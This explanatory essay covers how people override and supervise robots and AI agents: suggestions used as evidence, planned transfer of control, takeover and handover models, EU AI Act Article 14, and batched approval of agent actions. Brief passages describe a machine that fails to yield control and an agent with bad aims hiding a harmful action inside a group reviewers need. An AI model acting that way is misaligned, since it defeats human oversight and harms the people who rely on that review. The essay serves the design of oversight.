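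Suppose a robot is searching for a target and has five possible actions. It puts the chance that the target is to the north at 70% and to the west at 30%, so it plans to go north. A person suggests going west. If τ is 0.75, that suggestion has a probability of 0.75 if the target is to the west and 0.25/4 = 0.0625 if it is to the north. The chance that the target is to the west becomes

(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.0625) ≈ 84%.

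The robot now goes west and plans its later moves as if the target is probably there. If it had started out 95% sure that the target was north, the same suggestion would have raised the chance that the target was west to only 39%, and the robot would have kept going north.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in two simulated tasks. In one, a robot chases a hidden target around a grid. In the other, it explores a landscape and tries to sample only the valuable rocks. The simulated adviser knew the true situation and always suggested the best action under the robot's own policy. The table includes only suggestions that differed from the action the robot was about to take.

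| How the robot treated suggestions | Chase: score | Chase: suggestions | Rocks: score | Rocks: suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | −10.7 | – | 10.1 | – |
| Followed half, chosen at random | −6.8 | 15.2 | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| Followed them all | −1.6 | 3.7 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| Used them as evidence (τ = 0.99) | −1.8 | 3.1 | 16.4 | 2.8 |

A robot that treated human suggestions as evidence did almost as well as one that obeyed every suggestion. In the rock task, it needed only a third as many corrections because each one also improved its later decisions, while the robot that obeyed without learning kept making the same kind of mistake.

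Following half the suggestions at random gave a score between ignoring them all and following them all, so partial adherence was not the worst of the three. The score was slightly below the midpoint in both tasks, which would fit a small penalty for mixing the two approaches.

The method also tolerated mistakes. It still beat an unaided robot when more than half of the suggestions were random, whereas a robot that followed every suggestion did badly. But the method tolerates mistakes because the robot is free to reject suggestions, so it isn't a substitute for a binding override. It also assumes that the person disagrees with the robot about the facts. If a person objects because a plan is unfair, the robot may wrongly infer a fact that would explain the objection, such as an obstacle that doesn't exist. Asmar and Kochenderfer warn that an adviser with bad intentions would make the robot's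 model of the world less accurate.

These experiments involved one robot and no human participants. In a team, the other agents would also need the updated probabilities, or one would re-plan while the rest acted on the old ones. Existing systems use simpler versions of the idea. TCAS II can reverse its advisories when a crew doesn't comply, and the car-parts chain's algorithm recalculated stock levels after merchants changed its forecasts. Advice that allows for partial adherence instead takes overrides into account before they happen.

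### Planned transfer of control

A team may lose time waiting for a person's decision, before any re-planning begins. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe describe an office system in which each researcher had a software agent that could reschedule meetings, order meals and find speakers. At first, an agent either made a decision alone or handed it to its user and waited. This rigid approach failed badly because a user who didn't answer could hold up everyone else.

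One remedy was to let each agent plan a sequence of steps, such as trying to decide by itself, then postponing the activity, then asking its user.

An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. An agent has to decide whether its user will attend a meeting with six colleagues. If the agent gets this wrong, or has no answer when the meeting starts, the wasted time counts as a loss of 60 points. Postponing the meeting in advance counts as a loss of 12 points. If the user answers, the answer is always correct.

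| What the agent does | Chance of failure | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 40% | 24 |
| Asks the user and keeps the start time | 50% | 30 |
| Postpones, then asks the user | 10% | 18 |

Asking the user is the best choice if the agent can move the meeting, though it looks like a mistake if the meeting time is fixed. If postponing subtracted 20 points instead of 12, the agent should decide alone.

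The researchers chose between such sequences using Markov decision processes, the same kind of model as in the five-state example. Their system ran for more than six months and made thousands of decisions about when to involve people. The researchers judged its choices sensible, but that doesn't show whether the office ran better than it would have without agents. Users also wanted firm limits, such as a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, so the researchers added rules that the agents couldn't override.

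A person may also try to take control and fail, because an interface responds slowly or the system doesn't give way. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, model one person and one machine that share a goal, with only one of them in control at a time. Let Δ be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control. Trying to take over costs the person h and succeeds with probability p. The machine can instead cooperate in a handover, which always succeeds but adds a cost a. Compared with leaving the machine in control, the expected cost changes by

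- h − pΔ if the person tries to take over without the machine's help
- h + a − Δ if the machine cooperates.

An unaided takeover is therefore worth trying only if Δ is at least h/p, and a cooperative handover is better still if Δ exceeds a/(1 − p). The table shows the results for h = 2 and a = 3.

| Chance that an unaided takeover succeeds | Best to take over unaided | Best to arrange a handover |
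|---|---|---|
| 90% | Δ from 2.2 to 30 | Δ above 30 |
| 50% | Δ from 4 to 6 | Δ above 6 |
| 20% | Never | Δ above 5 |

When takeovers often fail, the machine should help with nearly all of them. But a person can't count on that help if the machine is faulty or pursues a different goal, so designers still need to make takeovers reliable without it. Banik and Hovakimyan apply the model to a vehicle that has to stay in its lane. Their model assumes that control passes completely, so it doesn't cover a person who takes over one agent while its partners carry on.

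### Showing what an override would change

Perhaps the simplest idea is to tell people what else depends on the action they are about to reject. For instance, a programming tool could warn someone reviewing a billing change that the checkout program relies on it. The reviewer could still reject the change, but would know to look at both.

Direct tests of this idea are hard to find. In the closest experiments from aviation, which Pritchett and Fleming summarise, changes to the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, whereas a training programme was effective. But a better view of nearby traffic doesn't necessarily tell pilots what the other crew has been advised to do, so a display of the actual dependency might work better.

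Zara's experience with its pricing display suggests that how information is presented matters, but it doesn't show that managers understood how one price affected the others.

Time also limits how much a display can explain. A code reviewer can spend ten minutes tracing a dependency, while a flight crew has about half a minute between the first resolution advisory and the closest approach. For decisions that fast, a simple rule or a default is more realistic than an explanation.

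### What the law requires

The aviation rule doesn't explicitly address coordinated advisories, but it suits them well because it bans the most dangerous response and removes the controller from the decision as soon as a pilot reports an advisory.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

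Article 14 does not explicitly require adjusting other outputs that depended on the rejected one. Its requirement for a safe state is more helpful, because a provider couldn't easily meet it with a stop button that might leave staff without a payroll account. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, which arguably includes knowing which outputs depend on each other.

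Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may be out of date.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, require a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on every exchange it uses. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had no instructions on when to disconnect their router.

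Cancelling every order doesn't necessarily cancel every part of a trade. If a firm has already bought an exchange-traded fund, cancelling its pending order to sell the matching shares leaves the purchase unhedged. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring firms to be able to shut down a trading system without causing disorderly trading, and to have plans for managing the remaining positions. It doesn't require them to cancel or complete both legs of a hedge together.

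### Supervising many AI agents

Approval tools for AI agents usually present one action at a time. They could instead present linked actions together. If agents propose 100 pairs of matching software changes and a reviewer rejects 10% of the individual changes without noticing the pairs, some pairs could be left with only one change approved.

| What the tool does with a rejection | Both changes made | Neither made | Only one made |
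|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects that change only | 81 pairs | 1 pair | 18 pairs |
| Holds back its partner too | 81 pairs | 19 pairs | 0 pairs |

The reviewer makes the same decisions in both rows. The tool prevents the mismatches without limiting what the reviewer can reject. It is still unknown whether the tool can reliably find the pairs.

Large groups of actions create a different risk. A reviewer may accept a doubtful action to avoid losing nine useful ones, and an agent with bad aims could add a harmful action to a group that people need. Groups should therefore be as small as the real dependencies between actions allow, and the agents shouldn't be the only ones to identify those dependencies. A test that runs the linked programs together could independently check some of the dependencies.

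While a person reviews a group of decisions, only the agents that depend on those decisions need to wait. If a review takes ten minutes and affects 5 of 16 agents, pausing those five uses 50 minutes of agent time, compared with 160 for pausing all of them. The office system provides some evidence for arranging delays this way, but its agents handled meetings and other routine tasks, not long chains of technical work.

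When a reviewer rejects a change, the agents need to know why. If the reviewer rejects a billing change because the code is hard to read, an agent should rewrite it and keep the matching checkout change. If the reviewer objects to using cents at all, the agents should drop both changes. An agent that has to guess the reason could easily choose the wrong response. Agents also have to read the message before they act. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, blocking the final step until an agent had read its messages made a large difference.

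When several people supervise the same agents, the aviation and satellite rules suggest giving one person authority over each group of linked actions. A handover should take effect only when the new supervisor acknowledges it. This arrangement could delay a supervisor who spots an urgent problem in someone else's group, so every supervisor might keep the power to stop any group, even though only the person with authority over it could edit it.

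These arrangements remain largely untested with people supervising AI agents. Researchers don't know whether reviewers examine a group of ten actions as carefully as ten separate ones, or whether having agents re-plan after a rejection gives better results than dropping the whole group. They could record one set of human rejections and replay it with three tools: one that rejects single actions, one that rejects whole groups and one that re-plans. They could then compare the results with full deference by running the agents without any rejections, and with full manual control by having people do the same work themselves.
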